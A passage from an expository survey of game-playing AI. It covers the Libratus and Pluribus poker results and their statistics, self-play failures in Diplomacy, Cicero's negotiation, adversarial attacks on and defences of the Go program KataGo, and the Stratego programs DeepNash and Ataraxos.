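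The players also had trouble telling whether a weakness was real. Online, they normally use software that displays statistics on an opponent's past play, but they didn't have it in Pittsburgh. McAulay said they were never sure whether Libratus had begun to fold less, and that waiting until evening to check the records cost them a lot of money. Kim pointed to the program's mixture of perhaps 10 or 15 bet sizes, when people usually manage one or two. Over the match, the players became more aggressive early in the hand, which Sandholm said was because they wanted to avoid the later rounds. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes him calling the program's analysis of the cards in those later rounds "perfect". If he was right about their motive, the players were favouring the rounds where Libratus still translated bets, which were also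 the rounds where the self-improver tracked their bets.

Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead and beat all four players individually. Kim lost the least and received about $75,000 in prize money. Libratus won at a rate of 147 mbb/hand (thousandths of a big blind per hand), and Brown and Sandholm write that poker players typically call even 100 immense.

Some reports misstated the size of the win. A Carnegie Mellon release, Spice (2017), *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, converted 147 mbb/hand to "14.7 big blinds per game". The correct figure is 14.7 per 100 hands, as Communications of the ACM reported. The researchers use "game" to mean a single hand, so the release overstated the margin a hundredfold. Losing 14.7 big blinds in every hand would be about twenty times worse than always folding. Polk, who had played Claudico, said the humans lost to Libratus at about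 2.5 times the rate at which Claudico had lost. That is roughly the ratio of the chip totals, but the Libratus match was 50% longer, so the ratio of the rates is 1.6.

### How strong the evidence is

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands are independent and identically distributed. On that assumption, two equally good sides would produce a result this extreme about once in 5,000 matches. The p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 225 mbb/hand for the margin. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the win, though the exact margin is uncertain.

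Both sides changed their play during the match, so the hands were not identically distributed. This affects what the win rate describes more than it affects the question of who won, because each deal is independent of earlier ones and luck still averages out. The figure of 147 mbb/hand is an average over many versions of Libratus and many human strategies, and no single version played enough hands to estimate its win rate precisely.

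The scores can't confirm that the nightly repairs worked, either. Libratus won 93 mbb/hand over the first 49,240 hands and 185 over the remaining 70,760, a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors. The players' tiredness and frustration could also have contributed to the increase. Kim told Engadget near the end that he had just had a very bad day and made many big mistakes. Sandholm said that all three new parts were necessary for the win, but Libratus never played the specialists with the self-improver switched off.

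The match still tested robustness much more severely than DeepStack's did. Specialists with money at stake pooled their findings for almost three weeks, and two of them had helped find Claudico's faults in the same way. They could also use the program's response times as clues, while by agreement Libratus did not use theirs. According to the Monitor, they found no consistent winning strategy. This is good evidence that Libratus had few weaknesses that skilled people could find, confirm and exploit before the next repair.

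The match tested Libratus together with a supercomputer that kept updating it, so the result is weaker evidence about the strategy Libratus had on the first morning. If the players found a bet that worked and the program had a better response the next day, the original weakness was real, and a copy without the self-improver would still have it. Brown and Sandholm reply that the repairs work against all opponents, not just those who prompted them. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that Libratus merely adapted to four people, since a sound response to a bet size should help against anyone who uses it. But the players' habits determined which bet sizes received a response, and another group might have found different gaps.

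Libratus's developers did not publish a measurement of its exploitability in full no-limit hold'em, and winning a match doesn't provide one. The figure of 119 mbb/hand is for a much smaller game. Libratus also has no published LBR result, and outsiders couldn't run the test because the developers withheld the code, citing the risk of misuse in commercial poker. The developers of DeepStack, the other program of that winter, tested it with LBR but not against a team of heads-up specialists like the one Libratus faced.

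If the scoring had corrected for luck as precisely as in the DeepStack study, about 12,000 hands would have measured the win rate with the same standard error. But the players would then have had two days instead of twenty to find a weakness in the program, and correcting for luck doesn't reduce the time that takes.

Later programs have probably surpassed Libratus, though the comparison is indirect. Libratus's developers wrote in December 2017 that they saw no point in paying for further matches against other programs. The comparison therefore relies on Slumbot, which had lost only narrowly to Baby Tartanian8. Supremus, a program by Zarick and colleagues that improved on their copy of DeepStack, beat Slumbot by 176 mbb/hand, and the commercial program GTO Wizard AI has since beaten it by a similar margin. Since win rates don't reliably carry over from one opponent to another, only a direct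 match could establish which program is stronger.

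## Pluribus and the Diplomacy programs: more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, provided the two take each seat equally often. The developers of DeepStack and Libratus could rely on this theorem, but most poker tables seat more than two people, and the theorem does not hold there. The program Pluribus nevertheless beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019. Self-play worked less well in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances. A program that had practised only against itself did badly among programs that had learned from people.

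### Equilibria that don't fit together

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand game. Players simultaneously pick points on a ring, each trying to be as far as possible from the nearest rival. With three players, any arrangement with equal gaps is an equilibrium. On a clock face, players at 12, 4 and 8 are each four hours from their neighbours, and none can get further away by moving alone. The same is true of players at 1, 5 and 9.

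Suppose players A, B and C each work out an equilibrium without consulting the others. A chooses the one with A at 12, B at 4 and C at 8, and goes to 12. B chooses 1, 5 and 9, and goes to 5. C chooses 2, 6 and 10, and goes to 10. A and C are only two hours apart, and A could do better by moving to half past one, which is three and a half hours from both rivals. The three positions are therefore not an equilibrium, even though each player took their position from one.

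In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player uses a strategy with the best possible worst case, the two strategies form an equilibrium. Two players who calculate different equilibria therefore still end up playing one.

The Lemonade Stand players could all gain from better coordination, so this version of their game isn't zero-sum. But three-player zero-sum games have the same problem, as a coin game shows. Three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays each of the others one chip.

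If everyone chooses at random, everyone averages zero. Each player is the odd one out a quarter of the time, losing 2 chips, and is in a majority of two half the time, winning 1. This is an equilibrium because no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players can gain by changing together. If two always show heads while the third still chooses at random, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 chip per round. If the two instead secretly agree each round on a random side for both to show, the third loses an average of 1 chip per round whatever the third player does.

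The two players don't need to conspire. "Everyone shows heads" and "everyone shows tails" are also equilibria. A newcomer who has learned to show tails loses 2 chips per round at a table where the others show heads.

Equilibria are also harder to find in these games. Nobody knows an efficient general method for three or more players, and CFR may not converge to an equilibrium. CFR still guarantees that, in the long run, it will do about as well against its practice opponents as the best fixed strategy would have. But those opponents are copies of itself, so the guarantee doesn't extend to other opponents. Schmid writes that it isn't even clear which strategies would be desirable in multiplayer games. Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating people, including elite professionals.

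### How Pluribus chooses its moves

Like Libratus, Pluribus starts from a blueprint that its developers computed by self-play, without human data. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, compared with six million for the Libratus blueprint. Brown and Sandholm estimated that it would cost about $144 in cloud computing. Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches for a better strategy after that.

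Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, but that calculation grows exponentially with the number of players. When several players remain, Pluribus usually has to stop earlier and estimate the value of the rest of the hand. A single fixed estimate would be dangerous because it assumes that opponents will never change strategy. In rock-paper-scissors with a secret first choice, that assumption can make always playing rock look as good as any other strategy.

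Pluribus deals with this by letting every remaining player, itself included, choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one type of action (folding, calling or raising) by five and then rescales the probabilities. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version biased towards folding folds 56%, calls 33% and raises 11%. CFR treats this choice as one more action in the game it is solving. A strategy that does well against only one continuation scores badly, because the opponents can pick another. But the opponents' options are all based on Pluribus's own blueprint, so the search doesn't consider every way people might play.

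The search has no worst-case guarantee, even for two players. As Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Pluribus estimates its opponents' ranges by assuming they have played as it would have. This is the "unsafe" approach that Claudico used on the river. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always solves again from the start of the current betting round, so its opponents can have a different strategy for their earlier actions in that round from the one it first assumed. It also plays the strategy from CFR's final pass instead of the average, which avoids some bad actions left over from early passes. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could make Pluribus easier to exploit, but they think its play is too unpredictable for anyone to do so.

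### Two experiments with professionals

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time over 12 days. The 13 professionals who took part included all four of Libratus's opponents, and each had won more than $1 million at poker. They received between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their luck-adjusted results.

In the second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Each received $2,000, and whichever of them did better received another $2,000. All players in both experiments started every hand with 100 big blinds.

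| Experiment | Hands | Pluribus ahead by, mbb/hand | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| One human, five Pluribus copies | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |
| – Elias only | 5,000 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 0.033 |
| – Ferguson only | 5,000 | 25.2 | 20.2 | 0.11 |

These scores all use AIVAT, the method that removed much of the luck from the DeepStack study's results. For the second experiment, the developers also replayed each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result, which averages zero.

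The p-values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether Pluribus was ahead. The first result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, so it would narrowly miss the usual 95% standard in a two-sided test. The professionals' lead over Claudico was about as strong statistically, and Carnegie Mellon called that a tie. The case for Pluribus is stronger because a second, independent experiment supports it. If Pluribus had no real edge in either format, two results this good would occur only about once in 500 attempts.

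### Ahead on adjusted scores, behind in chips

Pluribus lost chips to the five professionals. Kim and Sandholm give its raw score as −70 mbb/hand (standard error 88), a loss of about 700 big blinds over the experiment. Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, announced that it would have won about $5 per hand if each chip were worth a dollar. That figure is the AIVAT score converted into dollars, and on the same scale the raw score is a loss of $7 per hand.

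The two scores are consistent because the raw score is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −240 to 100 mbb/hand, which includes the adjusted result. Matching AIVAT's precision by counting chips would have taken about 124,000 hands, or five months at the same pace.

The claim that Pluribus beat five professionals at once therefore depends on AIVAT. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because it requires Pluribus's action probabilities, and the developers published the hands but not the code needed to work those out. Kim and Sandholm used an older method to correct the published hands only for the luck of the cards, and Pluribus was still behind, by 98 mbb/hand with a standard error of 85. Even so, they accept the original result.

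Even the adjusted score doesn't show that Pluribus was the best player at the table. If it won 48 mbb/hand, the five others together lost 48, or about 10 each on average. One of them could have won more than Pluribus while the rest lost heavily. After a modest correction for luck, six of the 13 professionals were ahead and seven were behind, but none of these results was statistically significant.

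Brown and Sandholm also point out that Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady, which they take as a sign that the players found no weakness to exploit. This is weak evidence, because with 5,000 hands in each half, the win rate could have fallen by 90 mbb/hand from the first half to the second without the drop being statistically significant.

### What the ban on collusion excluded

The organisers asked the players not to collude, which poker rules also forbid. Each player used a fixed alias, so the others could track their habits, and everyone knew which seat was Pluribus. The players did not know who the other people were, and the organisers asked them not to try to find out. They were also asked not to mention the experiment to anyone while it was running.

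These rules excluded coordinated play, in which two players might tell each other their cards, or take turns raising so that a third has to keep paying to stay in. The coin game shows that such a pair can beat an equilibrium strategy, but the experiments give no estimate of how much Pluribus would lose to one. The rules also excluded shared study of the kind Libratus's opponents had done, so each of Pluribus's opponents had to look for weaknesses alone.

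The ban on collusion is reasonable for a casino game, where colluding is cheating. It matters more if Pluribus is used as evidence about other settings. Brown and Sandholm list auctions and pricing among the real-world uses of equilibrium concepts, and collusion is a familiar problem in both.

The rules of poker probably helped too. Players can't negotiate or share a pot, and they fold most hands at their first decision, so many pots come down to two players. Self-play may work well in the six-player game because much of it resembles two-player poker.

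### Self-play at a table of strangers

In Diplomacy, players need alliances to get ahead. Seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Everyone chooses orders simultaneously, so the game has hidden information even though all the pieces are visible. A unit can support an attack by another unit, even another player's, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack order.

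*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play for the version of Diplomacy without messages between players. A player can have more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders in a turn, so one neural network proposes a short list for each player and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. DORA then uses regret matching to approximate an equilibrium among the listed options. To find orders that the first network overlooked, it makes small changes to promising ones and keeps those that do better.

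The researchers first tested DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. Top players of the variant could practise against it as much as they liked before the official games, but DORA still scored 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. It was also highly exploitable. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second program specifically to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of the games between them, so success against the best available people was again little evidence of how a program would do in the worst case.

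In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program at a table with six copies of another. If all seven were equally good, each would average 1/7 of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program built on human games. The "human-started" program used the same kind of self-play as DORA, but it began with networks trained on human games and kept drawing its list of possible moves from those networks.

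| Single program | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% or 7.5% (separate training runs) | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA scored below an equal share against six copies of SearchBot, but one SearchBot did far worse against six copies of DORA. A simple difference in skill can't explain both results, since the better program should do well against six copies of the weaker one. Even two versions of DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training each did badly against six copies of the other.

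Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably leads to different, incompatible equilibria. If two players would both benefit from attacking a third, they have to settle which of them attacks, which supports and where. Several arrangements may work equally well, and without messages each player has to guess what the other will do. A program that has practised only with copies of itself has learned one arrangement, and its supports fail if its neighbours expect another.

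More self-play wouldn't necessarily help, because the copies already agree with each other. The human-started program did much better among SearchBots, whose habits also came from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) extends this approach with a program that began from an imitation of human play and kept that imitation as a fixed reference throughout training, so that its strategy would not drift too far from what people do.

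Pluribus played against five humans in one experiment, and five copies of it played against one human in another. It finished ahead in both. The five-human experiment is the better test of whether a strategy learned by self-play works with players the program didn't train with. In the other experiment, the human is the only player who isn't a copy of the program, and Diplomacy shows how large a disadvantage that can be. Seven-player results therefore depend on the particular group of opponents as well as the program. To predict how a program will do among people, a developer has to know how those people play, and can't learn that from an equilibrium calculation alone.

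### Cicero's league games

Full Diplomacy includes private negotiation between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English. Meta trained it on games and messages from webDiplomacy.net. Cicero uses the conversation to infer what the other players believe and intend, plans its moves accordingly, and uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan.

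Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that it could succeed among league players, who were not necessarily the best in the world. But its opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so the games didn't test Cicero against people trying to find and exploit a program's habits. The results also don't show how much of its success came from negotiating and how much from choosing moves.

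### Separating tactics from persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 new games in which players knew from the start that at least one opponent was a program. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24, though it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers. As Austria, for instance, Cicero averaged 7.9 and people averaged 1.0.

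The researchers then asked how much of this came from talking. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three used their full language abilities in some games, while in others only messages about specific moves got through, or random messages from old games replaced their own. Compared with random messages, the best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games provide no evidence that Cicero needs its messages to play well, though the messages might matter more against human opponents.

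To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's planned moves before negotiations began. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. When the recipient was a person, human suggestions worked 21.1% of the time and Cicero's 10.9%. Software identified these cases, and about four-fifths of those it flagged were genuine. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that Cicero was much less persuasive than the people it was beating.

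Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. By the end of a game, players' guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 means finding every program with no false alarms. But copies of Cicero filled about two-thirds of the other seats, so if the score measures how well players found the programs, someone who labelled every opponent a program would have scored about 0.8. Experienced players did better than first-timers, which is more convincing evidence that Cicero has recognisable habits.

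People seem to have treated Cicero differently because they knew a program was playing. They marked about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of those to other people. They also suspected it of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people, although according to the software Cicero broke fewer of its promises than they did. Cicero's tactics were still good enough to win these games, but its league score came from games against opponents who had no reason to treat it differently from anyone else.

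## Go programs that beat champions and lose to simple attacks

Go has no hidden information, but it is relevant here because it offers the clearest measured gap between beating the best humans and withstanding a determined opponent. Neither DeepStack nor Libratus faced both a team of top specialists and an attacking program, but researchers have studied how the leading Go programs perform against both kinds of opponent.

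In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and programs have improved much since. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone head start against the open-source program KataGo. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin's 2–1 win surprised the Go world because KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

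Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, has beaten a KataGo bot after giving it nine handicap stones. Pelrine is no stronger than Shin, but had learned an attack that another program discovered.

### Training an attacker against a frozen copy

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

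In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built their attacker on the same design but trained it against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it. Because the attacker started from random play, it first faced early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers matched it against a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

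The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while it seemed far ahead, and the attacker passed too. Under the strict computer scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones made its large territory worthless. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

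They trained a second attacker against this corrected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. It also beat the original version, without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped it resist the attack, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

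These results give a lower bound on exploitability. An equilibrium player who took each colour equally often would score at least 50%. KataGo scored 2.7% at 4,096 visits, so if the programs split the colours evenly, its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. Without search it lost every game, which makes it as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Wang and colleagues therefore track how much computing the attacker uses as well as its win rate, which rules out the trivial method of training a stronger program for longer.

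### A ring of stones

Pelrine describes the pattern of the second attacker's games in *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker opens badly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is above 90%. The attacker then builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker encloses the ring from outside and eventually captures the whole ring. A human would easily see the trap, but KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

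KataGo's developer, David Wu, gives a likely reason in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has little data on them, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. Rings also have a vast number of variations, such as whether the ring is large or small and whether the group inside it is alive or dead, and each difference can change the right move.

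The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and the attack paper's first author, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in two games recorded in *Human games*. The attacker was at some disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a human's. Still, a novice beats the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This rock-paper-scissors cycle exists despite KataGo's strength, although earlier research had suggested that such cycles become less common as players get stronger.

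### A human learns the attack

Pelrine ranked one level below the top amateur grade, according to VICE's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. After studying the attacker's games, Pelrine played without computer help and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

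The attacking program did much worse against other programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, whereas Pelrine could adapt the attack to a new opponent. Other people have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one.

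### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, even when KataGo searched very little. But after more training against a May 2023 version of KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more of this training and two other defences. In one of the two, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods instead, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

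They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | Type of attack | Defender's visits | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
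| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the repetition rule. He suspects the network has learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters. The attack took only 6% as much computing as KataGo's training, though it works less well when KataGo searches more.

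Training on attacks worked against the attacks the defender had seen. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers, but it failed against new kinds of rings that look much the same to a human. The defence did make attacks require more computing. The separate attacker rarely won once the defender had 4,096 visits, and another attacker, described in *Iterated adversarial training*, won 91.5% of games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096. However, the ninth-round attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

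More rounds might eventually close the gap, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Searches that use less computing may help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations where a program makes mistakes and does not need to train an attacker. A real opponent would still have to steer play into those situations.

The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spots as the program is unlikely to expose them during training. However, their transformer program was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top humans, so a stronger one might do better.

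There is some evidence that combining convolutional and transformer layers helps. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on human games. They started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker beat their network in 24% of these games, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. But they did not train a new attacker against their network, and the original attacker had also failed against versions of KataGo that retrained attackers later beat.

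KataGo gained a transformer network in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. This is evidence about playing strength, but KataGo was already far stronger than humans when it lost to the first attacks. Until someone trains a new attacker against the new network, there is little reason to think the weakness is fixed.

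### What carries over to poker

Self-play in Go gave no bound on exploitability. Idealised forms of self-play converge to equilibrium, but that guarantee does not cover KataGo's combination of a neural network and limited search. Safe subgame solving, which Libratus used, has a bound, but it depends on estimates that nobody can check in full no-limit hold'em. The bound therefore gives reason to expect fewer exploitable weaknesses, but does not prove that there are none.

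Both attack papers suggest CFR as a possible remedy and mention that it has beaten poker professionals. That is weak support, since older Go programs similar to KataGo had also beaten professionals. The no-limit poker programs that lost heavily to LBR in 2016 also used CFR. Cepheus is a better example, because its developers measured its exploitability directly.

The method of learning seems to matter in games with hidden information. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that more training isn't guaranteed to make standard self-play programs less exploitable in such games. The program it introduces recomputes its strategy during play, as DeepStack does, and it quickly became less exploitable as it trained on Leduc poker and a small map of the board game Scotland Yard.

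A poker professional in a match also has far less opportunity to find a weakness than the Go attacker did. The attacker played more than a million games, according to VICE, against an opponent that stayed the same and whose network it could query. Libratus's opponents played 120,000 hands between them, against a program that kept changing. A poker player also has to wait for suitable cards, whereas a Go player can steer towards the same kind of position in every game.

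But KataGo's history also weakens the case for trusting a program because people have failed to beat it. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their attack. The four specialists who looked for a winning strategy against Libratus had only twenty days. Once a program had found KataGo's weakness, a human could exploit it without access to the network.

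Researchers have trained similar attackers for games with hidden information. The closest parallel is the program that learned to beat DORA at two-player Diplomacy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the method to Solly, a program for Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. In a small three-player version, the researchers trained a separate attacker for each seat against two fixed copies of Solly. The attacker needed only a small network. As with LBR, its winnings give only a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could win.

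How often a position comes up depends on who is choosing the moves. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, but Pelrine captured a ring in each of the 15 games against JBXKata005, including the game that the bot won. Flaws like KataGo's still hardly matter for many users, since someone who reviews ordinary games with it may never see a ring that it misjudges. It therefore makes sense for the developers to devote most of their training to normal play.

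## Stratego, Fog of War chess and Generals.io: the superhuman results of 2025 and 2026

Programs have recently beaten the best human players at the board games Stratego and Fog of War chess and the real-time strategy game Generals.io, all of which hide far more information than poker does. Two of the programs learned by self-play, the method that left the Go programs open to simple attacks. The third relies on a form of search that has no worst-case guarantee. All three papers call their program superhuman, but none measures its exploitability in the full game.

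### Why the poker methods don't carry over

Before solving a subgame, DeepStack and Libratus could list every two-card hand that either player might hold, at most 1,326 of them. In Stratego, a player wins by capturing the enemy flag. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights an enemy piece. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, count more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so no program can store a value for each one.

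In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. A computer can list the positions that are possible from a player's view, since there are rarely more than about a million. A poker-style solver needs more than this list, because the opponent's best move depends on the positions the opponent still considers possible, including some that the player has already ruled out. In each of those, the opponent has to consider what the player would think possible, and so on. The solver has to follow this chain until it adds no new positions. It is then common knowledge that the true position is in the resulting set, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

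Two positions are linked if one of the players cannot tell them apart, and chains of these links can connect a large set of positions. In heads-up hold'em, the set contains the 1,326 × 1,225 ways to deal two hands, or about 1.6 million. In Fog of War chess, it can contain more than 10¹⁸ positions, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) show in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. In their example, a chain of nine links connects two very different positions, each reached after two moves by each side.

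### DeepNash and its opponents

DeepNash, a 2022 program from DeepMind, avoided the problem by learning Stratego through self-play and using almost no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the game tree at about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, 10¹⁷⁵ times as many as in Go.

Simple self-play tends to cycle when information is hidden, as when players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to whatever beats the last move. DeepNash's learning method dampens this with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a coin game that can show the effect. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 chip from the second if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two-thirds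 of the time.

Suppose the reference strategy is 50–50, and each player maximises expected winnings minus η times the distance from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The players settle at 48% and 64% heads when η = 1, and at 64% and 69%, much closer to equilibrium, when η = 0.1. A learner can approach equilibrium by gradually lowering η, or by keeping η fixed and updating the reference to follow the current strategy.

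DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon, and DeepMind (2022) announced that the program had reached an all-time top-three ranking there. Sokota and colleagues dispute what this shows. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses to exploit repeatedly. Visitors to the 2023 world championship knew they were playing a program, and DeepNash won 19 games against them and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

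### How Ataraxos learns and searches

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learns from scratch by self-play. One neural network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. Early in training, when play is weak, the program makes large updates under a strong penalty, and it reduces both as play improves. Lowering the penalty too fast produced quick gains but made play less varied, which often made the program easy to exploit.

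Training took a week on 16 graphics processors and used about 160 million games, compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion. Sokota and colleagues put the cost below $8,000 and estimate that DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at similar prices.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches before each move:

1. A third network, trained on self-play games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces and produces a sample of complete boards.
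2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these boards, letting the move network choose for both sides. In the matches it looked 40 moves ahead, counting both players' moves.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the positions reached, which gives a value for the candidate move.
4. It shifts probability towards the moves with higher values, with one penalty for departing from the move network's original probabilities and a weaker one for departing from random play.
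5. It draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

The search took about 1.26 seconds per move. It has no equivalent of DeepStack's ceilings on what the opponent can earn. It also assumes that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would, much as Claudico's river solver assumed a particular opponent strategy. The penalty in step 4 for departing from the network limits the damage if this assumption is wrong. In tests against other versions of the program, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to scoring about 67% against the version without search. When the researchers removed the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the version without search, because the search had found moves that worked against the way the network plays but not against other opponents.

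### Ataraxos against the top players

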